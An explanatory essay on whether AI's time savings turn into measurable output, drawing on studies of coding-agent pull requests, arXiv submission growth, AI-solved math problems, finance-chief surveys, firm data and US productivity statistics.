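Merging a change shows that someone accepted it, but the change may not work as claimed. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 attempts by coding agents to make software run faster. Such work is convenient to study because researchers can run the program before and after the change. They tested 30 of the merged changes. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three fell short of it, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse.

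So about 60% of the accepted changes in this small sample were worth counting in full. Reviewers do seem to filter out some bad work, since only 6 of the 23 rejected changes that the researchers tested held up. (They called that test a pilot, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable.)

Quality also varies between agents. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) compared 37,623 pull requests from five coding agents with similar human ones from December 2024 to July 2025. Developers later undid 6.1% of the changes written by OpenAI's Codex, about half the rate for human changes. This counts against the idea that agents raise output only by lowering standards. However, people may have given Codex easier jobs, and developers don't undo every change that disappoints them.

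The gains may not last, either. An earlier study, *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), followed 807 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor. Development sped up only temporarily, while the code became more complex and stayed that way, which eventually slowed the projects down. A team that counts merged changes for three months could record a gain that it later loses to extra maintenance. Newer agents may write cleaner code or help with maintenance, so this result may already be out of date.

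### Twice as many papers

Output can rise sharply when there is almost no limit on how much people can produce, as with scientific papers. Researchers post papers on the website arXiv before any journal has reviewed them, and volunteer moderators check submissions only briefly. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that the site received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026.

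Monthly submissions to arXiv took eight years to double, then doubled again in two. At the earlier growth rate of about 10% a year, arXiv would have received roughly 24,700 papers in September 2026. It received about 15,600 more than that. AI probably explains much of the difference, because it can help with data analysis and code as well as writing. But no one randomly assigned scientists to use AI, and we can't tell from the count how many of the extra papers would have appeared without it.

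It is even less clear how much science the extra papers contain. According to Gault (2026), arXiv's moderators reported more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more cases where researchers split one study into several papers. Splitting a study increases the number of papers without adding any research.

The total value of the papers is their number times their average value. Since the number rose by 96% in two years, the average would have to fall by 49% for the total to stay the same. Nobody has measured the average, so science may have gained a lot from these papers even though some are thin. The same calculation applies to books on Amazon. Demirer and colleagues cite a study by Reimers and Waldfogel, in which new releases there tripled between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell. If the average fell by less than two thirds, the new books were still worth more in total than before.

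That calculation leaves out the work and delays that the extra volume causes for other people. September's submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets, or more than one for every five papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors submitted many low-quality papers, and that good papers could wait days or weeks as a result.

From 1 October 2026, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month as a stopgap. The biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026) objected that this ties the amount of published science to moderators' time rather than to how much science people do (she disclosed that Claude had organised her argument into a post). Her objection is fair for researchers who can now get from a question to a result in days, because the cap applies to their papers regardless of quality.

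### A count that nobody can pad

In mathematics, we can count results that people cared about before AI produced them. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers had mentioned them. People and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months before the analysis appeared in December 2026, more than in 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. The 32 include the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved with Claude in November.

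Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) quotes the analysis as finding that 95 of the top 300 problems were resolved in 2026, 88 of them by AI or people working with it.

Famous mathematical problems solved by AI are far better evidence of valuable output than the number of papers on arXiv. Splitting a study into three papers raises the paper count, but a solution to the Riemann hypothesis would count as one solved problem however many papers reported it. Other mathematicians had also worked on these problems, and so shown their interest in them, long before anyone knew which ones AI would solve.

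Even so, the number of mentions is only a rough guide to value. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, knew of no direct practical use for any of the results OpenAI published in October 2026. But in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), he expects mathematicians who come to understand the new ideas to find uses for them, some practical. If he's right, much of the results' value depends on further work by people or AI models, and an economist who measured output in 2026 would find almost none of that value.

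The number of problems newly marked as solved can also overstate how many new proofs were produced. On a well-known website that collects problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, 111 problems went from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. Some of these had been solved years earlier, and their solutions only came to light in that period, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). Finding those older proofs was still useful.

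### Output without a saved hour

The October results hardly fit the idea of saved time, because they came from a model rather than from mathematicians doing their usual work faster. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 open problems and published 372 results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that about 63% of them fully solved a problem and another 27% solved special cases. Almost all came from a single AI agent working from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

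The main input was computing. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took about three hours of computing and cost between $100 and $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, including them raises the cost per result about elevenfold, to between $1,100 and $11,000. That could still be cheap for solving a problem that had been open for decades.

Something similar could happen in an office. Suppose the report writer from the first section writes her own reports by hand, at 4 hours each. An agent also drafts two reports a week overnight, and she spends 2 hours on each, giving instructions and checking the draft. That leaves her 36 hours, enough for nine reports of her own, so she finishes 11 a week instead of 10. She has the extra report before she can take the saved time as a break.

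A survey could easily miss this gain. Asked whether AI had made her faster at writing reports, she might say no, because the ones she writes herself still take 4 hours. The American question about extra hours works better. Writing eleven reports by hand would take her 44 hours, so she should answer "4 more hours".

There is good reason not to apply the older results to AI in general. The Danish surveys, the first Korean survey and the large Microsoft 365 experiment all took place between 2023 and mid-2025, when most people used chatbots or assistants that needed constant attention. Agents can now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A worker whose day is already full can start an agent on a job she would otherwise never have reached.

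It's too early to conclude that agents solve the problem of missing output, though. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) counted 225.8 million commits and pull requests by coding agents on public GitHub as of 1 December 2026. That total shows a lot of activity, but it combines different units and doesn't measure how many people use the software.

### What these settings have in common

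Three conditions could explain why output rose in these cases. There was more work waiting, or people wanted as much as anyone could produce. Individuals got credit for what they finished. And few people had to approve the result. The studies fit this pattern to different degrees:

| Setting | Tool | More work to do? | Individual credit? | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call centre | Suggested replies, GPT-3 | Yes, while customers wait | Yes | None for each chat |
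| Three companies | GitHub Copilot, autocomplete | Probably | Partly | Code review |
| Cursor customers | Cursor's agent | Yes, backlogs | Unclear | Code review |
| GitHub releases | Autocomplete and agents | Open-ended | Often | Varies |
| arXiv | Many | Open-ended | Yes | Brief moderation |
| Mathematics | OpenAI's and Anthropic's models | Yes, known problems | Yes | Proof checking, partly by software |

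Of the possible reasons faster work raised output, having more work waiting has the strongest support. The illustrators in the earlier experiment saved time but had no third picture to start, so many of them stopped early. When the call-centre agents finished with one customer, they got another. But waiting work helps only if AI saves time. METR's developers had long lists of tasks and worked on their own projects, yet the tools of early 2025 didn't make them faster.

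Mathematics has an unusually long queue of open problems. The website Left to Solve lists 57,410 for AI agents to attempt and uses software to check their proofs. Anyone can invent more, such as finding some very distant digit of pi, but the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) argues that most of these would teach us nothing and that the good problems are running out. If so, the share of saved time that becomes extra output could be high today and much lower once the best problems are gone.

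Approvals limit output less than readers might infer from the table. Developers at the three companies needed code reviews, and their output still rose. A review holds back output only when reviewers run out of time. The report writer could turn nearly all of her saved time into finished reports if her manager could approve 13 a week instead of 10, even though he must approve every one. Reviewers can probably handle a quarter more pull requests, but they had much more trouble at the company in the previous section where the number tripled.

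The evidence on individual credit is weaker, because none of these studies varied it. The stronger link between time saved and output among self-employed Koreans suggests that credit matters, but they also have more control over their work. A call-centre agent may answer the next chat because it appears on her screen, not because she gets credit for it. On arXiv, credit may even encourage thin papers, since a scientist can add one to her list of publications whether or not it helps anyone. It is harder to get credit for a solved problem or a resolved complaint without doing something useful.

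The whole pattern may also reflect what researchers can measure. They can count chats, pull requests and papers because computers already record them, and work that comes in such units often has an obvious next unit and one person's name on it. Advice to a client or a well-run meeting is much harder to count, so we can't tell from these studies whether AI raised output there too.

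## Company results and national statistics

A company's revenue depends on all the work its staff do, including advice and meetings that nobody can count in units. Company results might therefore show whether AI raises output outside call centres and software teams. American finance chiefs said, on average, that AI had raised output per worker by about 1.8% in 2025, but their answers about revenue and staff numbers imply a gain of only 0.6%. National productivity has grown quickly in 2026, and economists disagree about whether AI is a major reason.

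### Two answers from the same finance chiefs

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports survey answers from 734 financial executives, collected near the end of 2025. Most were chief financial officers, and their firms varied widely in size and industry. The questions were about AI of any kind. *AI, productivity, and work*, by the same researchers, explains that investment in AI could mean anything from a ChatGPT subscription to hardware. Most of the money went on subscriptions, services and training, so the answers are probably largely about generative AI.

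The executives said how much AI had changed output per worker, revenue and employment in 2025, and what they expected for 2026. Their answer about output per worker is the perceived productivity gain. The economists also calculated an implied gain from the other two answers:

implied gain = Δ ln *Y* − Δ ln *L*

Here *Y* is revenue, *L* is the number of employees, and Δ ln is the change in the logarithm, which is nearly the same as the percentage change when the change is small. The changes in revenue and staff include only what the executive attributes to AI. For example, if AI raised revenue by 2% and cut staff by 1%, the implied gain is about 3%.

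| Firms | Revenue | Employment | Implied gain | Perceived gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 workers, 2025 | +0.54% | −0.01% | 0.55% | 1.67% |
| 500 or more, 2025 | +1.04% | −0.01% | 1.05% | 2.10% |
| Under 500 workers, 2026 (expected) | +1.82% | +0.08% | 1.74% | 2.97% |
| 500 or more, 2026 (expected) | +1.83% | −0.70% | 2.53% | 3.06% |

The implied gains in this table are differences between the averages. Baslandze and colleagues' figures for 2026 are slightly lower, at 1.62% and 2.41%, perhaps because some executives answered only one of the two questions. Across all firms, the implied gain was 0.6% in 2025, and executives' expectations implied a gain of 1.8% for 2026. The perceived gain of 1.8% for 2025 comes from the March version of the paper, as reported in *CFOs believe AI is paying off. Researchers aren’t so sure—yet* (Estrada, 2026).

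Nobody checked any company's accounts, although Estrada writes that the researchers used "actual revenue and employment data". An executive who says AI raised revenue by 1% has to guess what revenue would have been without AI, which is at least as hard as guessing how long a task would have taken. The gap is therefore a difference between two opinions held by the same people.

The executives also answered in broad bands. The economists counted "1 to 5%" as 3% and "little to no change" as zero. An average of 1.8% could therefore mean that 60% of executives chose "1 to 5%" and the rest chose "little to no change", while an average of 0.6% could mean that only 20% chose "1 to 5%". An executive who thought AI had raised output per worker by 1% and revenue by 0.9% could be recorded as reporting 3% and zero. Baslandze and colleagues found the same pattern when they tried other ways of turning the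 bands into numbers, but no method can recover the exact figures the executives had in mind.

### What revenue leaves out

Taken literally, the executives' answers for 2025 contradict each other. If output per worker rose by 1.8% and the number of workers stayed the same, total output also rose by 1.8%, but revenue rose by only about a third of that. Either firms charged less, or they haven't sold the extra output, or the executives were thinking of something broader than output when they answered.

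Prices could well fall. Suppose the report writer from the first section works for a consultancy and writes 13.3 reports a week instead of 10. If competitors also use AI and the price of a report falls from $160 to $120, the consultancy still takes in $1,600. Its implied gain is zero, although its clients get a third more reports. A firm with few competitors could instead use AI to find customers who will pay more for the same thing, which would raise its revenue without raising its output. Revenue also includes the cost of what the firm buys from suppliers, so it can rise without the firm adding more value itself.

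The survey gives some reason to think the revenue gains have little to do with saved hours. Among firms that invested in AI, those that did so mainly to develop or improve products had implied gains about 0.8 percentage points higher in 2025 than those that didn't. The difference was similar for firms that invested mainly to reach or serve customers. Wanting to cut labour costs made no clear difference. These are only correlations, and the motives and industry together explained just 6% of the variation between firms. If AI helps a firm advertise better, some of its new customers will come from rivals, and those sales raise the firm's revenue without raising the country's output.

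### Delay or optimism

Baslandze and colleagues think the gap mostly reflects delay, because staff spend time learning and experimenting before sales rise. They also think some of it reflects better quality that hasn't yet raised revenue. Their main evidence is that the perceived gains for 2025 closely match the implied gains for 2026 in all four groups of industries they studied, which would fit revenue lagging by a year.

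The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 2026 figures are forecasts by the same executives in the same survey. An executive who is too optimistic about AI would probably overstate both its past effect on output per worker and its effect on next year's revenue. John Graham, one of the economists, told Estrada that the executives may be "just optimistic about all the potential", though he thinks delay is the main reason.

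Executives sound optimistic in public about AI's effect on productivity. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) used a language model to sort statements about productivity from about 490,000 earnings calls, in which company managers discuss results with investors. About 95% of the sentences that linked AI to productivity were about future gains, compared with roughly three quarters of other sentences about productivity. The pattern was the same in 2023 and 2025. If gains usually arrived a year late, more executives should have described them as achieved by 2025. But this doesn't rule out delay, because managers want to impress investors and companies keep starting new AI projects.

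A third possibility is that each worker does produce more, but the extra output never becomes revenue. Drafts finished sooner may still wait for approval, or staff may write more reports for their own managers. In that case, the gap would not close over time.

Asking the same firms again would help test the delay explanation. If it is right, executives looking back on 2026 should report changes in revenue and employment that imply a gain of around 1.8%. If the implied gain stays near 0.6% while the perceived gain rises to 3%, optimism or lost output would be a better explanation.

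### Other surveys and studies of firms

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives in several countries about AI in general, not only generative AI. About 70% of firms used AI, but 80% reported no effect on productivity, according to TBPN Digest's *Fed research reveals 80% of firms report no AI productivity impact* (2026). The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or about half a percent a year.

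These answers fit the American finance chiefs' implied gain better than their perceived one. If a fifth of firms saw any effect, those firms would each need a believable 3% gain to produce the implied average of 0.6%, but a 9% gain to produce the perceived average of 1.8%. The comparison is rough because the two surveys covered different firms and asked different questions.

Studies that use company data don't rely on executives' accounts of what AI did, but estimating its effect from such data is difficult because productive firms are more likely to adopt AI in the first place. Nam (2025), in *How many Years Does It Take for AI Adopting Firms to Realize*, used an official Korean survey that covers most firms with at least 50 employees and has asked about AI since 2017. Value added per worker was 35% higher at firms with AI than at firms without it. Comparing firms of similar age in the same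 industry and year reduced the gap to about 14%, and also accounting for size, capital, exports and membership of a business group eliminated it.

Nam then followed firms before and after they first adopted AI. Their productivity didn't rise significantly compared with that of other firms, either immediately or up to five years later. The data end in 2023, so they mostly cover machine learning and other AI from before ChatGPT, including AI that firms developed themselves. An assistant that every office worker can use might have quite different effects. Nam also marks the paper as preliminary.

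The estimates do not rule out modest gains. One year after adoption, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3% to +4%, so the study could not have detected a 1% gain and might just have missed a 4% gain. For four or more years after adoption, the interval runs from about −9% to +1%, which is stronger evidence against a large delayed gain from those older tools.

*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), reports a more positive result for Europe. It uses data on more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States and estimates that AI adoption raised labour productivity by 4% on average, with no loss of jobs. Medium and large firms gained the most. The paper's summary doesn't single out generative AI.

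Better firms are more likely to adopt AI, so the researchers matched each European firm with similar American ones and used the Americans' adoption rate to predict whether the European firm would adopt. The prediction doesn't depend on how well run the European firm is, but the method works only if whatever leads the American firms to adopt AI affects European productivity solely through AI. If demand for a product is booming on both continents, firms that make it may adopt AI and become more productive at the same time, and the researchers would mistake the boom's effect on productivity for AI's.

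The researchers attribute the 4% to *capital deepening*, meaning that each worker has more equipment, software or other capital to work with. The figure is therefore hard to compare with time savings, because a firm that buys new machines along with its AI may produce more per worker even if nobody saves time by using a chatbot. The American finance chiefs' answers suggest that capital contributes much less, about 15% of the expected gain for 2026, because most firms rent AI by subscription and own little of the equipment behind it.

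The firm studies don't establish whether time saved with generative AI leads to more output. The Korean study mostly predates generative AI, and the European one can't separate the effect of AI from that of the investment that came with it. Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study found no effect on pay or hours, but it had no recent data on what firms produced.

### The Solow paradox and the J-curve

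In 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", an observation that became known as the *Solow paradox*. American productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s, and economists have since used the episode to argue that a new technology can take years to raise productivity. Electricity took even longer. Factories needed several decades to reorganise around it, according to Serdar Ozkan, one of the economists who studied the earnings calls (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Fed study*).

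Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed a more exact version in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A firm that adopts a major technology also has to retrain staff, reorganise work and clean up its data. These efforts are a form of investment, because they cost time now and raise output later. But unlike a new building, most of them don't appear as investment in the accounts or in official statistics. In its simplest form, the argument is

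measured output = true output − unmeasured investment

Suppose the consultancy has ten report writers, who together work 400 hours and write 100 reports a week. When it introduces AI, the writers spend 40 of those hours on training and building templates, and write only 90 reports. Once everything is set up, they write 120.

| Stage | Hours worked | Hours spent on setting up | Reports | Reports per hour |
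|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 400 | 0 | 100 | 0.25 |
| Setting up | 400 | 40 | 90 | 0.225 |
| Afterwards | 400 | 0 | 120 | 0.30 |

Measured productivity first falls by 10%, then rises to 20% above its starting level, roughly in the shape of a J. The fall is partly misleading, because the writers spent the 40 hours building something useful that measured output leaves out. If statisticians valued it at ten reports, output in the second row would still be 100.

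The later rise in reports per hour is real, but it can mislead economists who measure *total factor productivity*, the part of output growth left after subtracting the contributions of labour and capital. The templates and training are now capital that helps produce the extra 20 reports. Since nobody recorded them as capital, economists would attribute the whole gain to greater efficiency, when part of it is a return on the earlier investment.

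Firms go through these stages at different times, so the dip in measured productivity is shallower and longer across a whole economy than in a single firm. Productivity starts to rise while firms are still investing, once the returns from earlier efforts outweigh the time that goes into new ones.

The finance chiefs' perceived gain for 2025 was 1.2 percentage points higher than the implied gain, a difference equivalent to only about half an hour in a 40-hour week. The average worker could quite plausibly have spent that long learning to use AI. In a survey by Hinds and colleagues, digital workers said they spent several hours a week learning the tools and building agents.

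### What would count against a J-curve

The J-curve can be used to excuse any disappointing result, because a firm whose productivity hasn't risen can be said to be still investing. To test the theory, researchers need to measure the investment separately, for example by asking how many hours staff spend on training and reorganising. If the theory is right, firms that spend more hours on this should have a deeper dip in productivity and a larger gain later. If firms invested heavily and still had no gain many years after they stopped, the theory would be wrong about them. Evidence that workers spent most of their saved time resting or waiting for approvals would also count against it, since neither is an investment.

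Nam's estimates don't form a J-shaped curve. Compared with the year before adoption, productivity was 2.5% lower in the year of adoption, 0.5% higher a year later, 1% higher after two years, about 1% lower after three and 4% lower after four or more. None of these differences is clearly different from zero, so the pattern could be due to chance.

Nam offers a possible explanation under which the theory could still be right. Firms increased research spending and entered new lines of business when they adopted AI, but both effects faded within about two or three years. Perhaps many firms were only experimenting and never made the investment that the later gains require. That may well be true, but then waiting would not bring the gains unless firms also started to invest more.

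### A strong year in America

In the latest official figures, American output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026 and was 2.4% higher than a year earlier, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). The first estimate for the quarter was 3.6%, as Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported in November.

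The rise is less impressive over a longer period. The August edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts average productivity growth at 2.1% a year from the end of 2019 to the second quarter of 2026. That is faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019, but the same as the average since 1947. The current cycle also began three years before ChatGPT came out.

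In *Q1 2026*, Fleming (2026) argues that a revival is under way, estimating that the underlying trend had reached 2.5% by early 2026, the best since 1997 to 2005. He thinks technology companies are contributing, and that AI could be part of the reason. But he also points out that in 2025, fewer than 6% of the non-technology firms in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had built AI deeply into their processes, compared with half of the technology firms.

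Other economists explain the productivity growth without AI. Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics told Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) that output was growing well while hours grew slowly, partly because the labour force was barely growing. Slow growth in hours doesn't rule out AI as a cause, since a firm that needs fewer people because of AI would also hire less. But The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* notes that output has grown at least two percentage points faster than employment in nearly a third of the years since 1950. A gap of that size is too common to be good evidence that AI caused it.

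The sceptics' best figure is for total factor productivity. Economists at the St. Louis Fed note that it grew by only 0.07% over the year to the first quarter of 2026, adjusted for how intensively firms use their workers and machines. Output per hour grew by 2.9% over the same year. If both figures are right, nearly all of that growth came from other sources, such as more capital per worker or fuller use of existing staff and equipment. Workers who finish more with rented AI tools should raise total factor productivity, unless unmeasured investment hides the gain. But a single year's figure is very uncertain, and economists often revise it.

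Capital per worker may have grown partly because of AI, since technology companies are spending heavily on data centres. That would raise productivity, but through building and running AI rather than through office workers saving time with it. National output can therefore rise even if none of the time saved in ordinary offices becomes extra output.

Ozkan suggested to Lichtenberg that some gains may be invisible because AI makes things cheap as well as plentiful. If anyone can produce marketing copy, nobody pays much for it. This seriously distorts measures based on revenue, like the finance chiefs' implied gain. It should matter less for official productivity, because statisticians adjust for price changes. The gain is missing from official figures only if statisticians overlook the fall in price, or if firms write their own copy instead of buying it, which leaves no sale to record.

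### Industries that use more AI

If AI raises productivity, it should have grown faster in industries that use AI more. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter*, compared the share of firms using AI in each American industry with the industry's productivity growth from late 2023 to mid-2025. Where that share was 10 percentage points higher, productivity grew about 2 percentage points faster a year. AI adoption accounted for 19% of the differences in productivity growth between industries.

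The 2% a year in the comparison is much too large to be the effect of time savings alone. If AI saves everyone at an adopting firm 5% of their time, an extra 10% of firms adopting it would add about 0.5% to an industry's output per hour, and only once rather than every year. The firms that adopt AI are often large, so they may employ more than 10% of the workers, but hardly enough to explain the difference. Industries such as information services were already adding a lot to productivity growth before the pandemic, and they would probably have kept growing quickly without AI.

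Çakır Melek and Miller also examined which industries produced the national pickup. They compared each industry's contribution, which depends on its size as well as its growth, with its contribution in the 2010s. AI adoption explained less than 3% of the differences. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than information services' did, although manufacturers used less AI. The gains were also concentrated, since the industries with the lowest contributions, which together make up about 64% of the economy, added nothing on balance.

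*The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) makes a similar comparison using time savings instead of adoption. Industries that saved one percentage point more of their hours had productivity growth 2.7 points further above their pre-pandemic trend, with a correlation of 0.32, according to SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy*. Measuring growth against each industry's own trend is an improvement because it accounts for some industries having always grown faster than others.

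But the slope is again too steep, because it would be only about 1 even if all the time saved went into producing more. Workers could be underestimating their savings, or AI could be raising output in ways that don't save time. More likely, the industries that use the most AI had other advantages. Bick and colleagues say that the pattern doesn't prove AI caused the growth.

In Korea, the correlation between AI adoption and productivity growth across industries since late 2022 is −0.10. The true correlation may be the same there as in America, where the measured figure is 0.32, so the two results don't show that AI has worked in America and failed in Korea. If each comparison covered 20 industries, the American figure would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.14 to 0.67, and the Korean figure with one from −0.52 to 0.36. These ranges mostly overlap. A single industry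 can also change the result a lot. Korea's economy depends heavily on exports such as computer chips, and a good or bad year for chips affects measured productivity whether or not the industry uses AI.

### Why a 1% effect is hard to see

Bick and colleagues' potential gain of 1.1% would have built up over the two years after ChatGPT's release, which makes about 0.55 percentage points a year. Ordinary growth varies far more than that. Even the Bureau's own estimates for a single quarter often move by more:

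| Quarter | Earlier estimate, annual rate | Later estimate, annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% | 4.9% |

The 2.8% comes from the March edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Fleming reported an even earlier estimate of 0.8% for the first quarter of 2026, so the figure went down and came back up. The latest revision raised the annual growth rate from 3.6% to 4.9%, which changed the level of productivity by about 0.3%, because an annual rate assumes the quarter's growth continues for a whole year. A gain of 0.55% a year adds less than half of that 0.3% in a quarter.

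Averaging over more years helps, but slowly. Suppose productivity growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The average over *n* years then has a standard error of 1/√*n*. To see an extra 0.55 points with reasonable confidence, an economist needs the standard error to be at most half of that, so

*n* = (2 / 0.55)² ≈ 13 years

This assumes she knows exactly how fast productivity would have grown without AI. If only 30% of the saved time becomes output, the extra growth is about 0.17 percentage points a year, and she would need well over a century. So neither the lack of a clear jump in national productivity nor one strong quarter is evidence about whether there has been a gain of this size.

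Errors in counting hours can also be as large as AI's estimated effect on productivity. Fleming describes one possible source. Many employers include unauthorised immigrants in the staff numbers they report to the Bureau, but leave them out of the unemployment insurance records that the Bureau later uses to correct its totals. If the correction removed people who were still working, the official count of hours would be too low and measured productivity too high. Missing 1% of all hours would raise measured productivity by about 1%, as much as Bick and colleagues' estimate for AI. An error that stayed the same every year wouldn't affect productivity growth, but Fleming thinks this one may have become larger in 2024 and 2025, as more people started using AI at work.
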